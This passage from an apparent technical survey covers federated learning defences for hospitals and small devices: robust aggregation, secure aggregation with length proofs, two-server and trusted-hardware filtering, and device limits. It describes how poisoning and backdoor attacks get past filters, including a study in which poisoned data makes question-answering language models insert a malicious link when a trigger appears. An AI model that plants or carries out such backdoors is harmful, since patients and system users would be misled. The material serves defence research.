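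Results on a larger collection of 6,983 Alzheimer's MRI images look better. With three malicious hospitals and heterogeneous data, the trust weights averaged 95.0% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for FLTrust and 91.1% for FLAME. These figures come from a single run. In another single run, with four malicious hospitals, the trust weights reached 89.1%, compared with 78.8% for plain averaging. Without the Shapley value, accuracy dropped to 79.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from testing updates on validation data rather than from measuring their shape.

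One malicious participant received the highest Shapley value because its data resembled the test data. An honest hospital with unusual patients could receive a low value because its data differs from the test data. Karami and colleagues list separate analyses by age and scanner among the steps needed before clinical use.

Their detection figures are also inconsistent. For the attack that multiplies updates by 30 on OASIS, the system caught all malicious hospitals in one table and 47% in another, under what appear to be the same conditions. It was poor at detecting reversed updates and wrong labels on both datasets.

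### Backdoors that pass the filters

A backdoor is harder to filter out than noise because the attacker also trains its update to do well on ordinary images. Dao and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 participants, drew ten per round, and made 10% of them malicious. For handwriting, they used 3,550 writers and drew 30 per round. In one attack, which ran over 300 rounds, the attackers poisoned their data whenever the server selected them. In the other, called model replacement, they all took part in a single round and sent enlarged updates. The figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over 30 rounds.

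| Rule | Photos, repeated | Photos, one round | Handwriting, repeated | Handwriting, one round | Handwriting, repeated, rare inputs as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 99.4 | 65.2 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 93.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 26.4 | 0.7 | 88.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 85.6 | 0.5 | 93.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 96.5 |

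Clipping stopped the enlarged updates but did little against patient attackers who sent updates of ordinary size. The repeated attack was more successful with the trimmed mean than with no defence, possibly because trimming also removes honest values that would have counteracted a small but consistent push. Krum did well against repeated attacks with a fixed pattern but failed against the one-round attack on photos. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates in that attack resembled one another and so got low scores.

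None of the rules helped when the trigger consisted of inputs that honest participants rarely have. This is worrying for medicine, because the threat scenarios often target rare diseases, and few hospitals have the images needed to correct the model.

FLAME did worse than plain averaging on photos, where the repeated attack had a success rate of 84.2%. Only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious. In rounds with at least one attacker, rejecting participants at random would have been right about 15% of the time. Multi-Krum was the best detector at about 83%, but Dao and colleagues supplied it with the number of attackers in each round, which would not be available to a real server.

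IBA, an attack that computes its trigger to suit the model, succeeded 100% of the time on photos against all of these rules, even though Multi-Krum caught 82% of the malicious updates. The trigger exploits patterns the model has learned from honest data, so it fooled the model up to 60% of the time even before any poisoning, and no aggregation rule can filter out that part of the attack.

Attackers who know the defence's rule succeed even more often. Fenaux and colleagues tested their attacks against seven defences on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants. With one malicious participant, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time against clipping and 97% against Krum. It took two to reach 56% against FLAME. With eight, the attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time against every defence tested. The attacker in these experiments knows every honest update before sending its own, which a hacked hospital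 normally would not, so the results show how the defences can fail but not how often they would in practice.

Fenaux and colleagues explain the failures by the distance between malicious and honest updates. Robust aggregation stops updates that are further than some distance $\delta_1$ from the honest ones. Retraining the combined model on a little clean data removes backdoors that changed it by less than some distance $\delta_2$. An attacker who faces both defences has to stay between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, which is impossible if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$. They conjecture that pairs of defences meeting this condition exist, but have not proved it.

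Their best combinations, which add such retraining to Krum, FLAME or a third filter, withstood every attack the researchers tried. This is the most encouraging result for defending against backdoors, although the same researchers designed both the defence and the strongest attacks. The clean data amounted to 1% to 4% of the training set, which would be 1,000 to 4,000 X-rays for the ten hospitals.

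*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the filter in every round. The server becomes more sensitive when the updates are similar and more lenient when they are spread out, so that it excludes fewer honest participants with unusual data. It still keeps only the updates closest to a central group. *FAROS* reports better protection than earlier methods, but its text and tables give different success rates for the same tests. In one of those tests, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging by either figure.

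### Poisoned data at every hospital

All the rules so far are designed to find a minority of bad participants. But ten honest hospitals could each have a few poisoned records, for example if they bought training text from the same supplier or if fake patients visited all of them. Their updates would then be similar to one another, and all would contain the backdoor. The median would also be slightly poisoned, and rejecting every affected hospital would leave no updates to aggregate.

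Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *ProtegoFed* with language models that answer questions. They divided the training data among 25 honest participants and poisoned 10% of the examples at each one, so that a trigger made the model add a malicious link to its answer. On one dataset, a trigger made of inserted nonsense words worked 98% of the time without a defence and 97% with Krum, the median or the trimmed mean. The success rate stayed above 70% in 12 or 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, depending on the rule. On one dataset, however, the three rules reduced the success rate of a trigger based on writing style from 99% to between 8% and 19%.

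ProtegoFed removes poisoned examples instead of participants. Before training starts, each participant computes how every example would change the model, converts these changes into frequencies (much as audio software splits a sound into tones) and groups similar ones. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because they all train the model to make the same simple link between trigger and answer. One participant may have too little data to distinguish this group clearly. In one test, an existing filter run separately on each of ten participants' data found only 49% of the poisoned examples.

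In ProtegoFed, each participant sends the server the centre of its largest group of examples. The server combines the centres that agree and sends back a common centre, and each participant keeps only the examples grouped with that centre. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate to zero in all 16 combinations tested, with little change in ordinary accuracy. In the hardest case, roughly a quarter of the examples it removed were clean.

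These results come from general questions spread evenly over the participants, not from patient notes. Filtering single records could also exclude unusual patients, for example if notes about newborns form a small group far from the common centre. A hospital should review the records the filter selects for removal before training without them. The method also relies on participants to filter honestly, so it can only supplement the rules against malicious hospitals.

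### Choosing a rule

**The number of sites** rules out some defences. With two hospitals, the median is the same as the mean, and no rule can identify which of two conflicting updates is wrong. With three or four, the median can tolerate one bad hospital, as in the MRI-to-CT study. Krum needs at least five hospitals, and with ten its guarantee covers at most three attackers. In a federation of thousands of devices, comparing every pair of updates, as Krum does, takes much more computation than clipping.

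Strict aggregation rules reduce accuracy more when the hospitals' data are more heterogeneous. If the hospitals have similar scanners and patients, the median or a lightly trimmed mean loses little accuracy and protects well against crude attacks. But if one hospital is the only source of data on infants, these rules can remove what it contributes. Clipping with equal or capped weights is better in that case, and a person should examine unusual updates before they are excluded. A federation can measure the loss by training without an attack, once with the plain mean and once with the robust rule, and comparing accuracy at each hospital and for each patient group.

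A clean dataset is more useful than a more complicated aggregation formula. It makes trust scores and retraining possible, and it can show whether an unusual update helps the patients it came from. The dataset must include those patients, and someone other than the suspected hospitals should check its labels.

For the ten hospitals, one of which is a children's hospital, a reasonable starting point is to clip every update to the median length, cap each hospital's weight, and retrain the combined model on about 2,000 checked X-rays, including enough from infants. Trimming the highest and lowest values is an option if the comparison shows that it doesn't make the model less accurate for infants. To apply these rules, the server needs each hospital's update, or at least its length, but ordinary secure aggregation hides both.

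## Checking updates that the server cannot read

Robust aggregation compares the hospitals' updates with one another, but secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. Suppose nine hospitals send +1 for one parameter and an attacker sends −10. The sum is −1, the same as if ten honest hospitals had each sent −0.1. The median is +1 in the first case and −0.1 in the second, so the server can't work out the median from the sum.

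A malicious participant can also corrupt the sum itself by using masks that don't match the others'. In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary secure aggregation guarantees privacy but not a correct result, so such a participant can make the server compute almost anything.

### What each rule needs to know

Some rules need much less information about the updates than others, which makes them easier to run on hidden data.

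| What somebody has to compute | Rules that need it | Work for ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each update | Clipping | One check per update |
| Agreement with a reference update | FLTrust | One comparison per update |
| Distance between every two updates | Krum, Multi-Krum, FLAME | 45 comparisons of whole updates |
| Order of the values for each parameter | Median, trimmed mean | One sort for every parameter |
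| Accuracy of each hospital's model on test images | Trial scoring | Ten models run on every test image |
| Accuracy of models that combine different sets of hospitals | Shapley values | Up to 1,023 combinations, or a sample of them |
| The combined model only | Retraining on clean data | No access to single updates |

The median is harder to compute on hidden numbers than Krum, although it looks simpler. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, explain that earlier private systems chose distance-based rules because adding and multiplying hidden values is more efficient than comparing them. A comparison has to take the same time whatever the values are, because a quick answer would reveal something about them.

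Retraining the combined model on clean X-rays, part of the strongest defences Fenaux and colleagues tested, doesn't conflict with secure aggregation. But retraining only repairs damage, so another defence still has to limit how much one update can change the model.

### Proving that an update is short enough

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Lycklama and colleagues use such proofs to enforce a maximum length on updates that the server can't read:

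1. Each hospital reports the length of its update, and the server sets the maximum at 1.5 times the median. A minority of false reports can't move the median outside the range of the honest ones, so nobody has to verify them.
2. Each hospital shortens its update if necessary and rounds every parameter to a small whole number.
3. For each parameter $w$, the hospital sends a commitment $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is a secret mask. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides the value but prevents the hospital from changing it later.
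4. The hospital attaches a proof that the squares of its parameters add up to less than the square of the maximum length. It also proves that every single parameter is small.
5. The server checks the proofs, rejects any update that fails and multiplies the other commitments together.

If the masks of the accepted hospitals add up to zero, the product contains only the sum of the updates:

$$\prod_k g^{w_k}h^{r_k} = g^{\sum_k w_k}\,h^{\sum_k r_k} = g^{\sum_k w_k}$$

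Finding an exponent is normally infeasible, but the server can do it here because the sum is a fairly small number.

Step 4 needs both proofs because the numbers wrap around, as they do in secure aggregation. If they wrapped at 97, the square of a parameter of 10 would be 3 instead of 100, and the update's length would appear to be less than 2. The limit on single parameters prevents this.

For 262,000 parameters, creating the proof took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. Each participant sent 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without protection, and the server took about 20 seconds to check each update. These figures grow in proportion to the number of parameters. A ResNet-18 classifier has about 11 million, so each hospital would need almost two hours of computing and send about 3 gigabytes per round. Ten hospitals training once a day could probably manage that,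 but a phone could not.

Lycklama and colleagues also tried two ways to shorten training rounds, using an image classifier with 273,000 parameters and 48 participants. A round took 21 seconds with secure aggregation alone and would have taken about 2,250 seconds with full proofs of update length. Training in a compressed form reduced this to 208 seconds, but accuracy fell from 86% to 82%. Checking a random selection of parameters took 131 seconds and lowered accuracy by only one percentage point. The random check works only for a limit on single parameters, not on the length of the whole update, and it assumes that an attack pushes at least 0.5% of the parameters over the limit.

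*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system for small models on phones. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, each participant needs roughly 15 seconds of computing and sends 660 kilobytes. The system exchanges messages three times per training round, whereas its closest competitor needs 9 to 13 exchanges when there are 500 to 2,000 participants. Armadillo relies on a committee of 512 participants to help remove the masks, so ten hospitals couldn't use it in this form. EIFFeL, an older system, can check more than an update's length, but each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants. That rules it out for thousands of phones, though it may be acceptable for ten hospitals.

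The hospitals still have to trust the server to follow the protocol. Ma and colleagues argue that earlier systems, including RoFL, were presented as private against a malicious server without a proof that covers the version with length checks. They also list RoFL among the systems that must abandon a round when they detect cheating, whereas Lycklama and colleagues describe a server that discards the bad update and continues. Ten hospitals could accept either approach, provided they can suspend the cheating hospital before the next round.

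A proof can cover an update's direction as well as its length. In *ByzSFL* (2025), each participant calculates its own FLTrust weight and proves that it did so correctly. This stops a participant from inflating its weight, but it doesn't solve FLTrust's problem with unusual patients.

### Short updates that carry a backdoor

An update can satisfy the length limit and still contain a backdoor. If an insider relabels X-rays, the hospital's unaltered program trains on them, shortens the update to fit the limit and produces a valid proof.

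Lycklama and colleagues tested how much a limit on the length of updates helps by simulating a digit classifier with 30 participants per round and a photo classifier with 40. Without a limit, a single attacker could plant a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 or 100, but adding the limit prevented this.

In the next test, one attacker took part in every round. Attacks on images like those the honest participants held, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attacks on rare images got past the limit. The attacker taught the digit model to read European-style 7s, which have a crossbar, as 1s, reaching 50% success after 75 rounds. Teaching the photo model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks took 500 rounds to reach the same rate. Adding an artificial pattern to ordinary images also made them rare enough for the attack to work.

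The researchers consider this acceptable because a large system rarely picks the same phone many times in a row. But a hacked hospital takes part in every round, and if there are ten hospitals, it supplies 10% of the updates, compared with the attackers' 2.5% to 3.3% in these tests. For hospitals, the length limit therefore defends against sudden takeovers but not against an attacker who gradually targets a rare disease over many rounds.

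#### What noise adds

Differential privacy also limits poisoning. Suppose a backdoor would appear by chance in 1% of training runs without a certain hospital. If the whole run protects that hospital with an epsilon of 1, its participation can raise the probability to at most 2.7%, ignoring delta. But the noise this requires would ruin a model trained by only ten hospitals.

Patient-level protection needs less noise, but its guarantee weakens quickly as an attacker poisons more records. With an epsilon of 1, one poisoned patient record can make a backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely, while five can make it up to 148 times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the hospital's program clipping each record and adding the noise. An intruder who controls the training machine can turn off both steps, though an insider who can only change labels cannot avoid them.

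Noise may help more than the formal guarantee suggests. Lycklama and colleagues expect it to make rare backdoors harder to learn because it limits memorisation, but they did not test this. The same noise would make it harder to learn a rare disease from honest data. Noise that hospitals add themselves also makes honest updates less alike, so a filter that compares them has to tolerate larger differences.

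### Two servers that filter together

Two servers can compare updates that neither can read. Suppose hospital A splits its update, 4, into 61 and −57, and hospital B splits its update, 7, into 20 and −13. Server 1 receives 61 and 20, and server 2 receives −57 and −13. In a real system, the pieces are random numbers from a very large range, so one piece alone reveals nothing about the update.

Each server subtracts B's piece from A's. Server 1 gets 41 and server 2 gets −44, which add up to −3, the difference between 4 and 7. Krum needs the square of that difference:

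$$(41-44)^2 = 41^2 + 44^2 - 2\cdot 41\cdot 44 = 9$$

Each server can calculate its own square, but the last term multiplies a number from one server by a number from the other. The servers have to exchange protected messages for every such multiplication, and comparing two models takes one multiplication per parameter. After calculating all the distances, the servers apply the filter, add their pieces of the accepted updates and combine the two totals.

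Zhang and colleagues report that a private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds, just over four hours, for one round with a ResNet-18 model and 32 participants. Most of the computation in such systems goes into measuring the distance between each pair of participants' updates. Ten hospitals form only 45 pairs, compared with 496 for 32 participants, so the same method might take ten hospitals somewhat over 20 minutes per round.

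Zhang and colleagues reduce this further by compressing the updates before comparing them. Both servers use the same random matrix, so they can shorten their pieces without exchanging messages. The number of multiplications no longer depends on the model's size. Compression makes the distances less exact, so some bad updates may pass. The servers clip the accepted updates to limit the damage. The researchers report much faster training with almost the same resistance to attacks.

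Servers have less work to do if they check only the length of each update. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers learn only whether each update is short enough, and differential privacy limits what the final sum reveals. *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, also uses two servers and describes its protocol as efficient. However, *ScionFL* (2022) argues that ELSA is open to attacks that stay within the length limit, because it checks each update separately and can't run the median, the trimmed mean or Krum.

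The hospitals must trust the two servers not to share their pieces, because together they could read every update. Zhang and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol and that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers a server that alters results, but still requires that the two servers don't collude.

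Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that setting up such independent servers had been a struggle. Hospitals may find it easier because a university and a health ministry, for example, could each run one. Two virtual machines at the same cloud company, managed by the same administrator, would provide little protection.

### Filtering inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can run any of the rules, because the software inside it works on unencrypted updates. The hospitals first review a filtering program and agree on one version. In each round, they use attestation to check that the environment is running that version before they send their encrypted updates. The program compares the updates and can also test them on clean X-rays if the hospitals choose. It then combines the accepted updates and releases only the combined model.

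The hospitals still have to trust the chip maker, the program's reviewers and whoever can open the machine. A filter needs more careful programming than a plain average, because if it runs different code for a rejected update, the timing or the pattern of memory access could reveal which hospital sent it.

The program shouldn't tell participants how close they came to rejection. An attacker could use this to find the threshold and make its next update just small enough to pass. But an honest hospital whose updates never count should find out eventually, so the program could report repeated rejections to a small group at the hospitals after a delay.

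For a model with 11 million parameters, comparing ten updates in pairs takes about 500 million subtractions and multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. Protected memory may slow this down, so the hospitals should time their own model on the hardware they will use.

Ready-made support is limited. Of the 14 platforms Chen and colleagues surveyed, only Huawei's MindSpore FL lists trusted execution environments. IBM FL and Flower list both secure aggregation and Krum, but a federation may not be able to use both at once.

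### Comparing the sums of small groups

Secure aggregation can also run separately in several small groups, so the server can compare the groups' sums. *DSFL* (2025) combines this idea with two servers, but it also works with one.

If two more hospitals join the ten and the twelve form four groups of three, the server receives four sums instead of one. Each sum combines only three hospitals' updates, so a patient's record influences it more than it would a sum of twelve. The server can also calculate a hospital's update by colluding with the other two members of its group, whereas with all twelve in one group it would have to collude with eleven.

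The hospitals can add noise to make up for this, but each must add more than it would if all twelve shared one sum. For the noise in each group's sum to have a standard deviation of 1, each hospital must add noise with a standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 0.29.

If every honest hospital sends +1 and an attacker sends −10, the attacker's group has a sum of −8 and each of the other three groups has a sum of +3. The median of these four sums is 3, so the attack fails. Krum can't be used here because it needs at least five inputs to tolerate one bad input. If the server instead rejects the attacker's whole group, it also loses the updates from two honest hospitals.

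Two attackers in different groups can corrupt two of the four sums. The sums are then −8, −8, 3 and 3, and their median is −2.5, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The median moves it the right way only if both attackers are in the same group, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. If the server could see all twelve updates, their median would move the parameter the right way despite the two attackers.

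| Twelve hospitals in | Accomplices a server needs to expose one hospital | Groups two attackers can spoil | Does the median still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 groups of 2 | 1 | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 groups of 3 | 2 | 2 of 4 | Only if both are in one group |
| 3 groups of 4 | 3 | 2 of 3 | Only if both are in one group |

Changing the groups every round prevents the same honest hospitals from always sharing a group with an attacker, but it reveals more to the server. If updates stayed the same between rounds, four different groupings could be enough to calculate every hospital's update. Real updates change, but a server could still estimate lasting differences between hospitals. Fixed groups avoid this leak. In either case, the server shouldn't choose the groups, because it could group a hospital with two accomplices.

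A small poisoned update is also harder to detect in a group's average than on its own. Averaging three updates reduces an attacker's deviation to a third of its original size, but it reduces random differences between honest hospitals only to about 58% of theirs.

### With and without a trusted server

If the ten hospitals trust the server's operator with their updates, they should let it read them under a contract that treats them as patient data. The server can then use the clipping, weight limits and retraining described earlier, and a person can examine an unusual update from the children's hospital. Patient-level noise would limit what the operator learns but make the model somewhat less accurate.

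Participants may trust an operator with their data but not trust it to filter correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that reads the updates and then proves that it applied the agreed filter, which removes updates whose direction differs too much from that of the combined update. The proofs don't reveal anyone's update or how many the server rejected, although the server could still misuse what it reads. Creating and checking the proofs took minutes in the tests, and the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average under attack.

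If the hospitals don't trust the operator, protected hardware gives them the widest choice of filters, including tests on clean X-rays. This hardware suits them if they can get the program reviewed and control who opens the machine. Two independent servers avoid dependence on one chip maker, but they need two operators and more computing time, and their filters can't easily include tests on images.

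Hospitals that can't arrange either can use secure aggregation with length proofs and retrain the combined model on about 2,000 checked X-rays. The proofs stop one hospital from taking over the model in a single round, and the retraining gives some protection against slower backdoors. Splitting the hospitals into groups of three is a weaker alternative for a federation that expects at most one attacker. Ten hospitals also divide unevenly, into two groups of three and one of four, so the median is taken over only three values.

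## Fitting the safeguards onto small devices

The choice of safeguards for a device depends first on what it can store, compute and send. A hospital can run a server for two hours to prove that its update is short enough, but a battery-powered heart sensor may not have enough memory to train the model at all.

### Which devices can train

Most sensors and wearables contain a microcontroller, a small chip that combines a slow processor with very little memory. These devices often reach the internet through a gateway, a mains-powered machine such as a home router or a hub on a hospital ward.

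| Class | Example | Memory | Power and connection | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small microcontroller | nRF52840 | 256 kB | Battery, Bluetooth Low Energy | Only very small models |
| Larger microcontroller | ESP32-S3 board | 512 kB plus 8 MB external | Battery or USB, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Small models, in minutes |
| Phone | Any recent model | Several GB | Daily charging, Wi-Fi or mobile network | Yes, usually while charging |
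| Gateway | Raspberry Pi 4 | Up to 8 GB | Mains, Wi-Fi or cable | Yes |

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. A model with 100,000 parameters at 32 bits takes up 400 kB, already too much for a chip with 256 kB. Training adds a gradient for every parameter, and the common Adam method also stores two running averages for each. The total is then 1.6 MB, not counting training data or intermediate results. *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a device can't take part if peak memory use during training exceeds the memory it has. Owners usually can't add more, because the memory is built into the chip.

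Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, trained a network with 20,595 parameters on an ESP32-S3 board that costs $15 to $40. The network learned to distinguish a cup, a pen and a blank page using about 90 photographs. Training took 750 kB of memory, nine minutes and 0.07 watt-hours, while running the finished model took 235 kB. A common coin cell stores about 0.7 watt-hours, so about ten training runs would drain it. In one run the network classified seven of nine validation images correctly, but nine images are too few to judge its accuracy.

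Small microcontrollers do worse. In *RockNet* (2025), Gräfe, Mager and colleagues compared two ways to train on chips with 256 kB of memory. A neural network small enough for one chip finished training in four to eight minutes but reached only 36% to 52% accuracy on three datasets. The second method, split learning, divided a larger model among 20 chips that exchanged their data. It reached 68% to 92% accuracy but took five to 7.6 hours. Exchanging data this way may be acceptable within one home or factory, but not between patients.

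The radio often drains the battery more than computing does. On Gräfe and colleagues' chips, sending or receiving drew 3.67 times as much power as computing, and with 20 chips, communication used 82% of the energy.

Several methods reduce the work by training only part of the model. *FTTE* (2025) reports that updating selected parameters cut memory use by 80% and the amount of data sent by 69% on average. If the same memory saving applied to the 1.6 MB above, training would still need 320 kB. Niu and Dong (2025), in *Energy and Memory-Efficient Federated Learning with Ordered Layer Freezing*, leave some layers unchanged, chosen in a fixed order, and report 0.3% to 6.4% higher accuracy than earlier methods on standard image sets. Training only the last layer takes even less work, but *FTTE* warns that such shortcuts often make the model less accurate.

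Gateways have fewer problems. *FedX* (2025) measured training on devices that included Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. A round with 750 samples took 0.5 to 77.5 seconds, and exchanging the models took at most 3.44 seconds at 30 Mbit/s.

### What protection adds to an update

The 400 kB update contains 3.2 million bits. A radio running at 250 kbit/s, the nominal speed of Zigbee home sensors, takes 13 seconds to send it, and a slow long-range link at 1 kbit/s takes 53 minutes. The comparison below ignores lost packets and other overhead.

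| Update with 100,000 parameters | Size | At 250 kbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit values, with or without masks | 400 kB | 13 s | 53 min |
| 8-bit values | 100 kB | 3 s | 13 min |
| 8-bit values with masks, 1,000 devices | 225 kB | 7 s | 30 min |
| Encrypted and masked | 9.6 MB | 5 min | 21 h |
| With a proof of length | 29 MB | 15 min | 64 h |

Masking makes 8-bit values larger because each masked value must have room for the whole sum, and the sum of 1,000 such values can need 18 bits. The figures in the last row are scaled down from measurements by Lycklama and colleagues.

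Masking itself can take little computing time. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), five participants each masked an update of 46,860 parameters in 10.4 milliseconds, with no extra traffic per round after they had exchanged keys. However, the test used a standard processor, and each participant had only four partners. If the time grows in proportion to the number of partners, masking with 999 others would take about 2.6 seconds on the same processor and much longer on a microcontroller. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) reduces the work by giving each participant only a few partners. As with small groups of hospitals, the server can then expose an update by colluding with fewer participants.

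Encryption adds more overhead. Emmaka and Tran (2025) combined homomorphic encryption with masks on a Raspberry Pi 4 in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*. With 50 simulated participants, each needed 432 milliseconds to protect 8,192 values and sent 787 kB, about 12 times the size of the original 64-bit numbers. The encrypted row in the comparison applies that ratio. A microcontroller would also have to send the result in small pieces. *Optimizing Split Learning Latency in TinyML-Based IoT Systems* (2025) lists a limit of 512 bytes per Bluetooth Low Energy message on the ESP32-S3, so 9.6 MB would take 18,750 messages.

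A time of half a second on a Raspberry Pi is encouraging for gateways, but it is little evidence of how a heart sensor would perform. Emmaka and Tran ran the server and all participants on one machine, so the test had no network delays, and no participant dropped out. They suggest secret sharing to recover from dropouts, which would add messages and computing time.

### Poisoning a home intrusion detector

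An attacker may not need to break into the machine that trains the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) attacked a system in which home gateways monitor the traffic of cameras, plugs and other devices. Each gateway trains a model of normal traffic for each type of device, and a server averages the gateways' models. The gateway raises an alarm if a device's traffic doesn't fit the model.

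The attacker controls some of the devices but none of the gateways. An infected device mixes a little malicious traffic into its normal traffic, preferably at busy times. As long as the detector raises no alarm, the gateway stores all the traffic as normal data and trains on it. After a few rounds, the shared model accepts the malicious traffic in every home. In tests on five types of device, the malicious traffic could reach about 37% of the amount of normal traffic before the detector raised an alarm.

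Nguyen and colleagues used recorded traffic from 46 devices and from Mirai, malware that turns home devices into a botnet. In their main experiment, 100 simulated gateways monitored weather stations. When 20 of the gateways had infected stations and malicious traffic equalled 35% of normal traffic, the detector accepted all the malicious traffic. It still recognised all normal traffic correctly, so no false alarms would have warned users. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected station.

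The system trains a separate model for each type of device, which makes a 20% share of infected devices more realistic, even in a large federation. If 10,000 homes take part and 500 of them own a certain weather station, an attacker reaches 20% by infecting 100 stations. A single flaw in that product could let the attacker infect all 500.

Two defences failed. The first split the models into two groups by their distance from one another and discarded the smaller group. With 25 poisoned models out of 100, it caught the attack when malicious traffic equalled 30% of normal traffic but missed it at 20%, when the attack still succeeded completely after three rounds. The researchers used this defence as a stand-in for Krum and similar rules, which they did not each test.

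The second defence clipped the updates and added noise. The attack still reached a 100% success rate after four rounds, and the strongest noise lowered the detector's accuracy on normal traffic to 94.2%. About 6% of normal traffic would then trigger false alarms, which few households would tolerate.

### Newer experiments on device data

*SecureDyn-FL* (2026) tests an intrusion detector that encrypts its updates, using an attack rate of 50%. It reports accuracy separately for targeted and untargeted kinds of traffic, which makes targeted attacks easier to see. If the 50% refers to participants, there is no honest majority, so the test is severe but a poor guide to ordinary risk.

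For wearables, *Risk-Aware Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2025) describes MedGuard-FL, in which a smartwatch sends its readings to a phone, the phone passes them on in encrypted form, and a hospital gateway trains the model. The gateway adjusts the privacy noise and the sensitivity of its anomaly filter to the patient's long-term risk and current vital signs. The researchers report that MedGuard-FL neutralised label flipping, backdoors and other attacks with manageable delays.

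In this design, an attacker who fakes a patient's vital signs might also change how strictly the gateway filters that patient's data. The cloud server is supposed to use both secure aggregation and a filter for malicious updates, which requires either one of the more resource-intensive methods from the previous section or a filter that works on group sums.

### Problems that hospitals rarely have

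The owner of a device has physical access to it and can open it, copy its keys or feed it false signals. For example, somebody could strap a heart sensor to another person without changing its software.

Unpatched devices remain exposed to known flaws. Nguyen and colleagues consider patching ineffective as a general solution because the flaws vary so much between products. The support periods in the Cyber Resilience Act will help with consumer devices, but devices often stay in use after their support ends.

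When a device drops out, the server can't tell whether it lost its connection or an attacker withheld its update. Lowering a device's trust score each time it disappears would mostly penalize people with weak batteries or poor reception. But attackers can also drop out deliberately, because each dropout during secure aggregation makes extra work for the remaining devices. The server should give a missing update no weight, leave the device's trust score unchanged and investigate only if many devices of one type disappear together.

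Slow devices cause a similar problem. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have new sensors that meet a ten-minute deadline, and the other 200 have old ones that don't. The model might then detect 95% of dangerous heart rhythms in the first group and 80% in the second. The overall rate would be 92%, which looks fine but hides the lower rate among the patients excluded by the deadline.

Training only on idle, charging devices also introduces bias, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the resulting models can largely ignore some kinds of data. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (2025) describes waiting for the slowest device when devices gather their own energy, which reduces the bias but can slow training considerably. A compromise is to let slow devices take part in every third or fourth round, with a longer deadline and a smaller part of the model to train.

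### Checking devices and their owners

Secure boot and attestation let a server check a device's software before it accepts an update:

1. The manufacturer stores a different private key in a protected part of each chip.
2. When the device starts, code that nobody can change checks the signature on the main program and runs it only if the signature is valid. This is secure boot.
3. Before a training round, the server sends the device a random number.
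4. The device signs this number together with a hash of its software, and the server compares the hash with its list of approved versions. This is attestation, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer.

The exchange takes a few hundred bytes, so even a slow radio can carry it. Each device needs its own key, because an attacker who extracts a key shared across a product line can fake any number of devices. With separate keys, breaking into one device gives the attacker only one identity, and the server can reject a second update under the same key.

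In the 2020 attack, every gateway could have passed attestation, because they ran the correct software on poisoned data. An attacker may also exploit a flaw in an approved program after it has started. Removing versions with known flaws from the approved list blocks attacks through those flaws, but excludes people whose device manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. The excluded devices should still receive the model, and the federation should check how well it works for their users.

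*Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (2021) suggests a further check that admits only devices whose network behaviour matches their purpose. This check would exclude, for example, a blood pressure monitor that scans the internet for open ports.

**Identity limits** make fake devices less useful. In the earlier example, an attacker added 1,000 fake sensors to 9,000 genuine ones. If each genuine sensor has a different owner and the attacker has ten accounts, the server can draw accounts at random and then pick one device from each. This cuts the attacker's share from 10% to 10 of 9,010 accounts, or about 0.1%. The protection depends on how hard it is to open an account. Requiring an email address is a weak barrier, and requiring a prescription or a purchase record is a much stronger one.

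### Limiting what one device can send

Random selection leaves most devices out of most rounds, which saves their batteries and gives an attacker fewer chances to participate. The server then clips each update it can read, so clipping requires no extra computing power on the device.

A compressed format can do part of the clipping. If an 8-bit value can represent only changes between −0.01 and +0.01, a device cannot send −10. It can still change all 100,000 parameters by the maximum amount, producing an update of length 3.2, so the server must also limit total length. Masking removes the limit on individual values, because a masked value may hide any number in the larger range.

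Updates that contain only some of the parameters need a similar rule. If each device chose which parameters to send, the masks wouldn't cancel and the choice might reveal something about the data. The server should therefore announce one list of parameters for the round. When it can read the updates, it should reject changes to parameters that aren't on the list.

### Combining updates at a gateway

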